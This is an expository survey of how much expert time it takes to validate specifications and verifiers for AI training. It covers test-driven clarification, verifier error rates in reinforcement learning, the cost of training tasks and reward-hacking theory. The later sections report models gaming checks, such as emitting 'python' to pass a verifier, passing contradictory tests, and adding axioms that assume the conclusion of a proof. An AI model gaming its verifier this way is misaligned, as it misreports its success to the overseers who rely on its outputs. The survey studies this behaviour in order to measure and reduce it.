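A model can also compare a specification with the original request and list the differences. Audits like this found most of the known faults in AnnalsChallenge after specialists had finished reviewing it. Yao and colleagues gave each of their 200 statements to two AI reviewers, one to compare it with the source and the other to look for errors in the Lean code. After up to two rounds of repair, both reviewers passed 139 statements without comment and had only minor complaints about the other 61. These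 figures don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), a library of formalized economics and computation research, combines model audits with human review. A model judge checks that every statement in a paper has a Lean version and that the two match. The definitions and theorem statements go into one short file without proofs, and a dashboard records which ones a person has approved. Reviewers can therefore skip most of the library's 986,391 lines of Lean. But nobody systematically validates the shared definitions that models wrote for the library, and approved statements may depend on them.

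### Asking about the inputs where programs disagree

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that uses examples to find out what the user wants. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests for the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user approves or rejects the test's expected result, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. It can then repeat the process with the remaining programs.

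In one example, a user requests a function that recognizes lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder might show the user "aa_bb_cc" to find out whether it should count. If the user wants exactly two words and says no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts that string. If p programs pass a test and q fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger, so an even split scores 1 and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0.

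A question that splits the programs evenly is useful because either answer removes half of them. With 16 programs that all behave differently, four such questions leave one, whereas a reader might have to study all 16. If a request leaves ten independent yes-or-no choices open, it has 1,024 possible readings, but the expert only has to answer ten questions. The expert's time then depends on how many decisions the request leaves open, not on the length of the code. Each question is also about a concrete case, which is easier to judge than a formula.

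Fifteen programmers tried TiCoder on three short tasks, each with one correct program and four faulty ones. Without it, they evaluated the code correctly 40% of the time. When they approved or rejected two tests first, this rose to 84%. They also reported much less mental effort. Lahiri's later article calls the participants professional developers, but most were doctoral students. The researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs, so the tests were certain to be useful.

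Users did less well when asked to supply the expected result themselves, getting 64% correct. On one test, half of them gave 3 as the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. The right answer is 0, and everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer had approved it. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

A larger simulation used the reference solution, instead of a user, to answer the questions. GPT-4-turbo's first-choice program was right for 70% of problems with no questions, 81% after one and 83% after five, so most of the benefit came from the first question. Unlike the reference solution, real users would sometimes answer wrongly.

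### The regress

A machine can check code against a specification, but checking the specification requires something else to compare it with. Another specification or a set of examples could also be wrong. Lahiri argues that the only oracle for a specification is the user, because nobody else knows what the user intended.

Every method above can miss errors in a specification. Two models can misread a request in the same way, and a solver will then prove their specifications equivalent. Proving a specification equivalent to a reference doesn't show that it is correct if the reference is wrong, as it arguably was for half of the CLEVER problems. Mohammad and Sheikh's consequences come from a model's reading of the theorem, so if the model misreads it, the consequences will be wrong too. TiCoder asks the user, but only about cases where the candidate programs differ. If a user wants to drop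 every number that appears more than once, and all the candidates keep one copy, no test will separate them on that point and the user may never be asked about it.

The regress shows that some human judgment has to remain, though not necessarily much. An accountant who compares two independent sets of books can't be certain that either is right, but will still find many errors. Similarly, the checks above remove specifications that are inconsistent, trivial or unstable, so the user can focus on the few questions that only the user can answer. Sometimes the user doesn't have an answer yet. For example, someone who asks for a word-rotation function has probably never thought about empty words, and has to choose when asked.

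### How much expert time remains

In the TiCoder study, the average time per task fell from 328 seconds without TiCoder to 284 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy improved more, so the time per correct judgment (average time divided by success rate) fell from about 14 minutes to under 6. But the participants were choosing among short programs, and the study did not measure how long it takes to validate a full specification.

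*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) timed six people on a larger job, producing formal models of a system from its requirements. Writing the models by hand took them 278 to 510 minutes, while checking and lightly editing an AI system's versions took 20 to 42 minutes. The AI system's versions matched an expert's reference at 93% to 97%, but this doesn't show how many of the remaining errors the reviewers caught. The study also compared checking a specification with writing one, not with reading the output.

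Some validation still takes experts a long time. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared Lean versions of 20 research papers with the originals, with two experts checking each paper. They found 21 discrepancies, even though every statement had a complete proof. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts spent about eight person-months annotating the examples used to test how well models judge faithfulness. Developers need labels like these to test automatic checks, but they can reuse the labels.

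No published study appears to have timed experts validating the same specifications with and without machine checks and counted the errors they missed. The potential saving is large. Using the first section's figures, a specification used only once saves time if it takes less than 1.8 hours of expert time. If a model writes the specification, the expert can spend all of that time on validation. A 42-minute review would therefore save time even for a single output, provided it caught the faults that mattered.

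## Reusing one verifier across many training attempts

A specification that checks only one output is worth writing only if it takes very little effort. But during training, a model may attempt the same task hundreds of times, and one specification can score every attempt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works this way. A verifier, which is a checker together with its specification, scores the model's attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely.

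### One step of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide each step of GRPO, a common version of the method, into four parts:

1. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at one task.
2. The verifier scores each rollout, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
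4. It adjusts the model so that rollouts above the average become more likely and those below it become less likely.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass counts for (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all 8 had passed or all 8 had failed, every rollout would count for zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

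### What reuse saves

If an expert spends 20 hours on a verifier that scores 100,000 rollouts, that averages 0.72 seconds of expert time per rollout. Spending ten minutes reading each rollout would take about 16,700 hours, more than 800 times as long.

Few specifications score that many rollouts, because each task usually needs its own theorem statement, test suite or correct answer, even though one checker can serve every task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model on 618 Dafny tasks and ran the verifier about 200,000 times, or about 323 rollouts per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 320 rollouts per task, with 64 in each of five training runs.

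In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, who runs the data company Mercor, gives the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours to build. Spread over 320 rollouts, that is nearly two minutes of expert time per rollout. If reading a rollout takes ten minutes, building the task reduces expert time about fivefold, which is useful but far less than 800-fold.

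Automatic checking is also much faster than expert review. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes training on 10,000 theorem statements with four attempts at each, which took less than a day on four graphics processors. An expert would have needed more than three years of full-time work to read those 40,000 attempts. To keep training fast, the system limited Lean to 15 seconds per proof and counted slower checks as failures, so it may have rejected some correct proofs.

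### How verifier errors change the score

Let p be the chance that a rollout is right, a the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. Right rollouts contribute p(1 − b) to the expected score and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)a. Together these make

expected score = a + (1 − a − b)p

The first a is the same for every rollout, so it disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average. The remaining factor, 1 − a − b, is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong rollouts. If a is 10% and b is 20%, right rollouts average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for an error-free verifier.

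Rad and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens if the errors are random. With a positive gap, the model still improves, but more slowly. With no gap it has nothing to learn from, and with a negative gap it gets worse. When they added random errors to the scores of Python programs, the model went from improving to getting worse at about the predicted point.

On a hard task, a large share of the accepted rollouts can be wrong even if the verifier's error rate is small. Suppose 1% of rollouts are right (p = 0.01), and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong rollouts (a = 0.01) and rejects no right ones (b = 0). Of 10,000 rollouts, all 100 right ones pass, but so do 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted rollouts are wrong. If half the rollouts were right (p = 0.5), about 99% of those accepted by the same verifier would be right.

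Whether this harms training depends on which wrong rollouts pass. The next table compares a verifier that errs at random with one that always accepts one particular mistake. Both accept 99 wrong rollouts.

| Kind of rollout | Number | Average score, random errors | Average score, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| The particular mistake | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Any other mistake | 9,801 | 0.01 | 0 |

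If the verifier's errors are random, it rejects every kind of mistake 99 times out of 100, so the gap is still 0.99 and training discourages the mistake. The systematic error causes training to encourage the mistake as strongly as the right answer. The mistake then becomes more common, which raises the false acceptance rate, so a low initial rate is not much reassurance.

The training program receives only the total score. A pass rate of 2% could mean that the model is right 2% of the time, that half of the passes are wrong, or that the task is impossible and every pass is wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) showed that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted outputs. Finding them takes a separate audit. An expert could read 20 of the 199 accepted rollouts in just over three hours, enough to notice that about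 half were wrong.

### Experiments with random errors and wrong answers

Models tolerate a fair amount of random error in the verifier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems while deliberately corrupting its test results. When they reversed every result in 20% of the groups of rollouts, the final score stayed within 1 point of normal training, although a loss of about 3 points is within the uncertainty. Reversing the results of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score more, by about 2 points. Reversing a whole group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the unaffected groups outweigh it.

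False acceptances seem to reduce a trained model's performance more than false rejections do. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 10% rate of false rejections lowered a small model's average benchmark score from 48.4 to 47.8, while a 10% rate of false acceptances lowered it to 46.8.

Some earlier experiments suggested that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the wrong answers scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

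Zhu and Kang also checked 600 real tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query. Human annotators had written the reference queries, and 372 of them (62%) needed correction. Training on the uncorrected tasks gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. More rollouts do not average out such errors, because every rollout for a task is graded against the same wrong query.

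In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well when 60% of the answers were wrong. When 90% were wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example, even though about 120 correct examples remained.

### Experiments with systematic errors

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that theories of verifier error mostly treat each error as independent. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the errors follow a pattern. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that consistently made one kind of mistake.

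When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. False acceptances were more harmful. If the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but mostly kept its arithmetic correct. Once nearly every answer passed, it had little reason to improve. If the word was "python", the model began to write code-like text followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the accuracy for each case:

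| Verifier | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% |
| Also accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

Real false acceptances can be less damaging than this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 Python tasks, once with the original three or so tests per task and once with about a hundred others. Average training scores were 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger suite, because the original tests accepted more programs. But on new tasks, the two versions of the main model differed by 0.20 points. An audit found that nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs, and the rest failed the larger suite for other reasons.

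The two results probably differ because a habit has to work on many tasks before training reinforces it. Writing "python" passed the verifier on every sum, but Zhang's tests accepted a different bug on each task, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow during training. Zhang's models were small and their training was short, so a stronger model might find a habit that they did not. Deliberate exploitation of a verifier is a more serious danger.

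Zhang also found a low-effort way to decide which tests need an expert's attention. Before training, the model writes 16 programs per task, and a computer runs both sets of tests on them. The tasks where the original tests accepted many programs that the larger set rejected were mostly the ones that later rewarded wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the problem.

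### Rules and models as verifiers

For mathematics problems with a short final answer, a verifier can compare the answer with the key by fixed rules or ask a language model whether they match. Fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they may fail to recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equal. Gupta and Joshi quote error rates for both kinds on the same mathematics test, and the last column applies the formula above:

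| Verifier | False acceptances | False rejections | Gap (1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The rules are better here on both counts, but they do worse as answers become more varied. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based verifiers recognized only 86% of right answers on average and 78% on a harder set. They also missed more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. A rule-based verifier good enough for one generation of models may therefore need more work for the next.

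Huang, Zeng and colleagues let a small language model reconsider only the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the trained model's average score from 55.0 with rules alone to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. They then trained a verifier for this job. It judged a fixed set of answers more accurately, but during reinforcement learning the model being trained found patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted. Accuracy on a fixed set is a poor guide to how a verifier will perform in training, because training changes the answers it has to judge.

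Model-based verifiers are most useful when answers are hard to check by rule, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong verifier matters much more in those cases. Verifier strength also mattered when Plesner and colleagues replaced their Python tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. A 30-billion-parameter verifier led to a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the tests, while a 4-billion-parameter verifier led to only 0.704.

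### Training against Lean and Dafny

A proof checker rarely accepts a wrong proof, so the errors that matter are mostly in the statements being proved. In training for mathematics, even these errors do little harm. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof. A model turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, many more than experts could have written or checked, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. A mistranslated statement is still a valid problem, and proving or disproving it is still good practice, although the result would not settle the original question.

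A program specification has to be more accurate, because the model also chooses the program and a weak specification rewards a useless one. In Tan's first experiment with Dafny, the average score on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, but some of the gain came from faults in the specifications. The specification for a packing task required only a non-negative result, so the model returned 0. For a task about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, so the model called that function. This specification was strong enough but gave away the solution, as the complete one-line specification for removing duplicates would.

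Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the original request and how much of the solution they revealed. Only 1,149 passed. When a model of the same size was trained on these, its score peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A larger model that could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, solving 31.1% of new tasks by the end of training.

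### What a training task costs

Developers usually buy tasks as part of an environment, the setting a model works in, such as a copy of a website or a code project. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, while one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack.

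The environment is easier to reuse than the tasks. If a $20,000 website supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. The tasks need more expert work. In Foody's example, a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500. Foody says task prices range from $50 to $10,000.

Foody says some labs buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, which would take 500,000 hours of expert time if each task took ten. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, the equivalent of nearly 5,000 people working full time. Foody has an interest in describing a large and growing market, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that reusable verifiers have made expert time a minor cost.

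High computing costs may encourage labs to spend more on experts. Erdil and colleagues estimated that 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $480, or $2,400 per task over five training runs. A lab that bought a poor $100 task to save money would waste much of that computing. The estimate was a forecast from August 2025, and their company, Mechanize, sells training tasks, but the reasoning holds whenever computing costs more than the expert's work.

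### Why tasks wear out

The model learns from a task only when some rollouts in a group pass and others fail. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n rollouts has both passes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% |
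| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One said that a lab might drop a task at around 70%. Groups of rollouts still nearly always contain both successes and failures at that rate, so the likely reason is that the lab can learn more by spending the same computing on harder tasks. False acceptances matter most at the lower end of this range. If 2.5% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts 1% of incorrect ones, 28% of the passes are wrong.

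Training systems for theorem provers automatically spend less time on theorems that are less useful for training. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover that spends less time on theorems it has proved several times in a row, those it has never proved, and those with a one-step proof. By the end of AlphaProof's training, only a fraction of its 80 million statements had been neither proved nor disproved.

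A verifier can score any number of rollouts, but only a limited number of them teach the model something. Running more rollouts therefore doesn't require more expert time, but improving the model does, because each improvement makes some tasks too easy to learn from and somebody has to supply harder ones. Harder tasks also tend to take longer to build. Foody expects labs to move from tasks that would take a person up to ten hours to tasks that would take 100 or even 1,000 hours.

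Labs can share some of this cost. Suppliers sell many tasks to several labs, and an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much, according to two founders Barber and Denain interviewed. A task that the strongest model has mastered can also train a weaker one.

### Environments generated by models

If models could write the new tasks and their verifiers, replacing exhausted tasks would mainly take computing time. This already works for formal proofs, as AlphaProof's 80 million statements show, and it has started to work for programs. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write specifications for 20,000 Dafny functions, with no human annotation of individual examples. They cite an earlier project in which two computer scientists took about 220 hours to specify 50 simple programs. At that rate, 20,000 would take about 88,000 hours. However, this comparison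 makes the model look better than it is, because the Dafny verifier also accepts weak specifications.

Foody argues that a model can't reliably write grading criteria for tasks at the limit of its own ability, because it might get half of them wrong, which is too many for training. Foody sells the human alternative, but the argument is plausible, since a model that doesn't notice a mistake while doing a task may well overlook it again when writing the criteria. Foody makes exceptions for some programming tasks, for training a weaker model on a stronger one's tasks, and for computer security, where one model can attack a system that another defends and the score depends on whether the attack succeeds.

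A known correct solution also helps identify bad tests. In an audit described by Gupta and Joshi, models wrote new tests to repair weak programming tasks, and 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the correct solution. An automated repair loop that ran the code fixed 9 of 11 weak tasks for a total of $3.60. For a new task beyond the model's current ability, somebody still has to produce the first correct solution or find another way to recognize one.

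## Whether stronger optimizers need more complete specifications

A specification that works for today's models may stop working for the next ones. A gap in the specification does no harm if a weak model can't exploit it, because the model will either do the task or fail. A stronger model, or the same model with more attempts, may find outputs that satisfy the specification but not what the expert meant. If so, experts would have to spend more time writing more complete specifications as AI improves.

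### A search over passing candidates

In the simplest model of the problem, a search examines n candidates that pass the specification, and a share e of all passing candidates are unintended. The chance that the search meets at least one of these is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose that one passing candidate in 10,000 is unintended (e = 0.0001):

| Passing candidates examined (n) | Chance of meeting an unintended one |
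|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

To keep the chance of finding an unintended candidate at 1% while the search grows from 100 candidates to 100,000, the expert would have to make the specification a thousand times stricter, so that only one passing candidate in ten million was unintended. Nobody could confirm this by sampling, because by the 3/n rule for random tests, someone would have to read about 30 million passing outputs without finding an unintended one.

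The model assumes that candidates are independent, that e stays constant, and that unintended candidates score at least as well as good ones. The last assumption matters a lot because all passing candidates tie if the checker only reports pass or fail. A system that stops at the first pass then returns an unintended candidate with probability e, however many more it could have examined. A longer search adds risk when the system also ranks the candidates and the unintended ones tend to rank higher.

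The share e depends on the task and the model as well as the specification. Let g be the chance that an attempt is right, and x the chance that it passes without being right. Then e = x/(g + x). If x is 0.002% and g is 20%, about one pass in 10,000 is unintended. If the task is so hard that g is also 0.002%, half of the passes are unintended. This is also why small verifier errors matter more on hard training tasks. A stronger model raises g, which lowers e, but it may also raise x, so theory alone can't settle whether exploitation rises or falls with capability.

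### What happens to omitted requirements

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes an objective that omits some of the things a person values. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system value four things equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The four compete for users' limited attention, so the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement.

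The starting levels below are invented, and no level can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimized | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimized | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| Fully optimized | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A weak optimizer that stopped at the second row would look like a success, but a stronger one would continue to the last row and leave the designers worse off than at the start.

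Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at a fixed point, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. They also prove that the loss can be as large as you like if an omitted feature can fall far enough and pushing any feature to an extreme eventually lowers the total value.

Both results assume that the omitted features compete with the included ones, which is often true of software. For example, Breen and colleagues' specifications left out speed, and many of their verified programs ran out of time or memory. When an omitted requirement doesn't compete with the stated ones, an optimizer gains nothing by sacrificing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let the person revise the objective as conditions change, but each revision takes more of that person's time.

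### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A proxy is a score that stands in for the real goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two behaviors in the opposite order to the real goal. Suppose someone values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because it sometimes ties sets of rooms that differ in value but never reverses their order. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

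Almost no proxy is safe once behavior can be random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of actions is possible, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the real goal does, or if either the proxy or the real goal ranks all behaviors equally.

The result is easy to see with a pass-or-fail specification. Suppose it accepts every right output and one wrong one. For single outputs, moving from a fail to a pass never makes things worse, because every failing output is wrong. But compare two models that attempt the task many times:

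| Behavior | Average score | Outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, fails the other half | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always gives the wrong output that passes | 1 | 0% |

The specification ranks the second model higher, so training against it can replace an honest, mediocre model with a useless one.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist if only a finite set of behaviors is possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this, as no such proxy exists when there are just two behaviors. A proxy can only rank two behaviors correctly, wrongly or equally, so it cannot be both informative and simpler than the real goal.

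Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the behaviors the proxy misranks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only when optimizing the proxy makes the system do worse on the real goal than it did at the start. Under this definition, training against a test suite with gaps is not reward hacking if the code still improves.

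*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a safe objective must contain when a very capable system optimizes it. In its model, the minimum is D/a bits, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer and a is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. If one outcome in 100 is safe, the designer wants a 50% chance of safety, and a is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or only 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest totals of millions of terabytes or more, because they suppose describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

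They also assume that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about outcomes outside its group. Many specifications generalize much better. For example, the one-line specification for removing duplicates determines the right answer for every possible list. The argument is more worrying for goals that nobody can state so briefly, such as running an electricity grid well. Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can fix any failure after identifying it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

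### Early experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed objectives in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied model size and, in some cases, training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed objective and lower on the real one. The real score fell for five of the nine objectives, suddenly for four of them.

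In one traffic simulation, the real goal was short commutes, but the objective rewarded high average speed. Small models let cars merge onto the highway. Larger models held the merging cars back. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but it lengthened the average commute. Tests on the small models would not have predicted this behavior.

Some flawed objectives did no harm. In the Atari game, one objective rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the real goal was to score points. Larger models survived longer and also scored more points.

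Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of searching harder. They used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers, and the imitation picked the one it scored highest. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The curve followed

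score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

The decline is slower than the first table might suggest, because d grows slowly with n, from 1.9 at n = 100 to only 3.2 at n = 60,000. If the score peaked at n = 1,000, then under the formula it would not fall back to its starting level until n reached about 50 billion, far beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested.

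Imitations gave better results when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. But when Gao and colleagues used a model five times as large to write the answers, the score peaked at almost the same d, and the imitation overrated the answers by almost the same amount. In this experiment, the amount of search mattered but the size of the model being optimized did not, though they compared only two sizes.

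Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much human judgment a longer search needs. They find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of either d² or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Since d² also grows with the logarithm of n, the number of candidates, making good use of ten times as many candidates takes at least about ten times as many comparisons, so expert time grows with the search. This limit applies to scores that a model learns from examples of people's preferences, but not when an expert can write the requirement down directly.

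### Exploitation rates in recent models

Recent experiments on programming agents give mixed evidence on whether stronger models exploit specifications more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written description. Models had instructions to follow the description, so any pass was an exploit. More capable models generally passed more often, and GPT-5, the strongest of them, passed on 54% of one set of tasks from real projects. But newer Claude models exploited the tests less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

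*EvilGenie* (2025) also found that, among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer and more capable models showed less exploitation. All three coding agents it tested exploited ambiguous problems far more often than clear ones, which suggests that better problem descriptions would reduce exploitation.

How developers train a model seems to matter more than its capability. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Each task had a standard version and a harder one with the same shortcuts. Four of the models show the pattern:

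| Model | Task success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally successful but had very different exploitation rates. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 started from the same base model, so the base model can't explain the difference in their exploitation rates. R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly by imitating examples. Other parts of their training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

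Difficulty has a more consistent effect. All 13 models exploited the harder tasks more, though the individual increases for models that started near zero could be due to chance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found that exploitation rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested. The formula e = x/(g + x) predicts this rise if harder tasks lower g, the chance of an honest success, and leave the shortcuts as easy as before. Greater capability raises g, so a stronger model may exploit less on old tasks but just as much as before on the harder ones that people then give it.

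In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. The gap was larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

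Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but failed together, so the gap also measures ordinary programming ability. The cause matters little to an expert who relies on the visible tests, because a longer program can be wrong in more ways that those tests don't cover.

More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and the largest gaps often grew. One search found a genuine program that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It ended up selecting an unintended program that ranked higher because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

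More complete tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for a database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a compiler grew by 25 points.

Instructions can reduce exploitation with very little effort. On one set of Zhong and colleagues' self-contained problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests cut its exploitation rate from over 85% to 1%. With the same instruction, o3's rate was still 33%. On tasks from real projects, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, but adding an option to end the task and flag it for a person cut the rate further, to 9%. The option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. It also takes some expert time, because someone has to look at the flagged tasks.

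*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, infers no general effect of scale from these rates, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The experiments do show that a more capable model does not always exploit a given specification more.

### When the model writes the statement too

Lean checks a proof against a statement, so a model that writes both could choose a statement that is easy to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem consists of premises in English and a conclusion that may or may not follow from them. The models had to turn the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove or disprove the theorem.

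When a model wrote everything in one pass, 87% to 99% of its files compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic exploitation. Even when they told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the models often reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A model judge classed 77% of the 124 wrong answers that had a valid proof as based on faithful translations.

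The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and theorem, then had to write a proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a proof attempt had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analyzed, it had assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this. Its errors were mostly in the first stage, where it sometimes mistranslated a premise in a way that made the proof easy.

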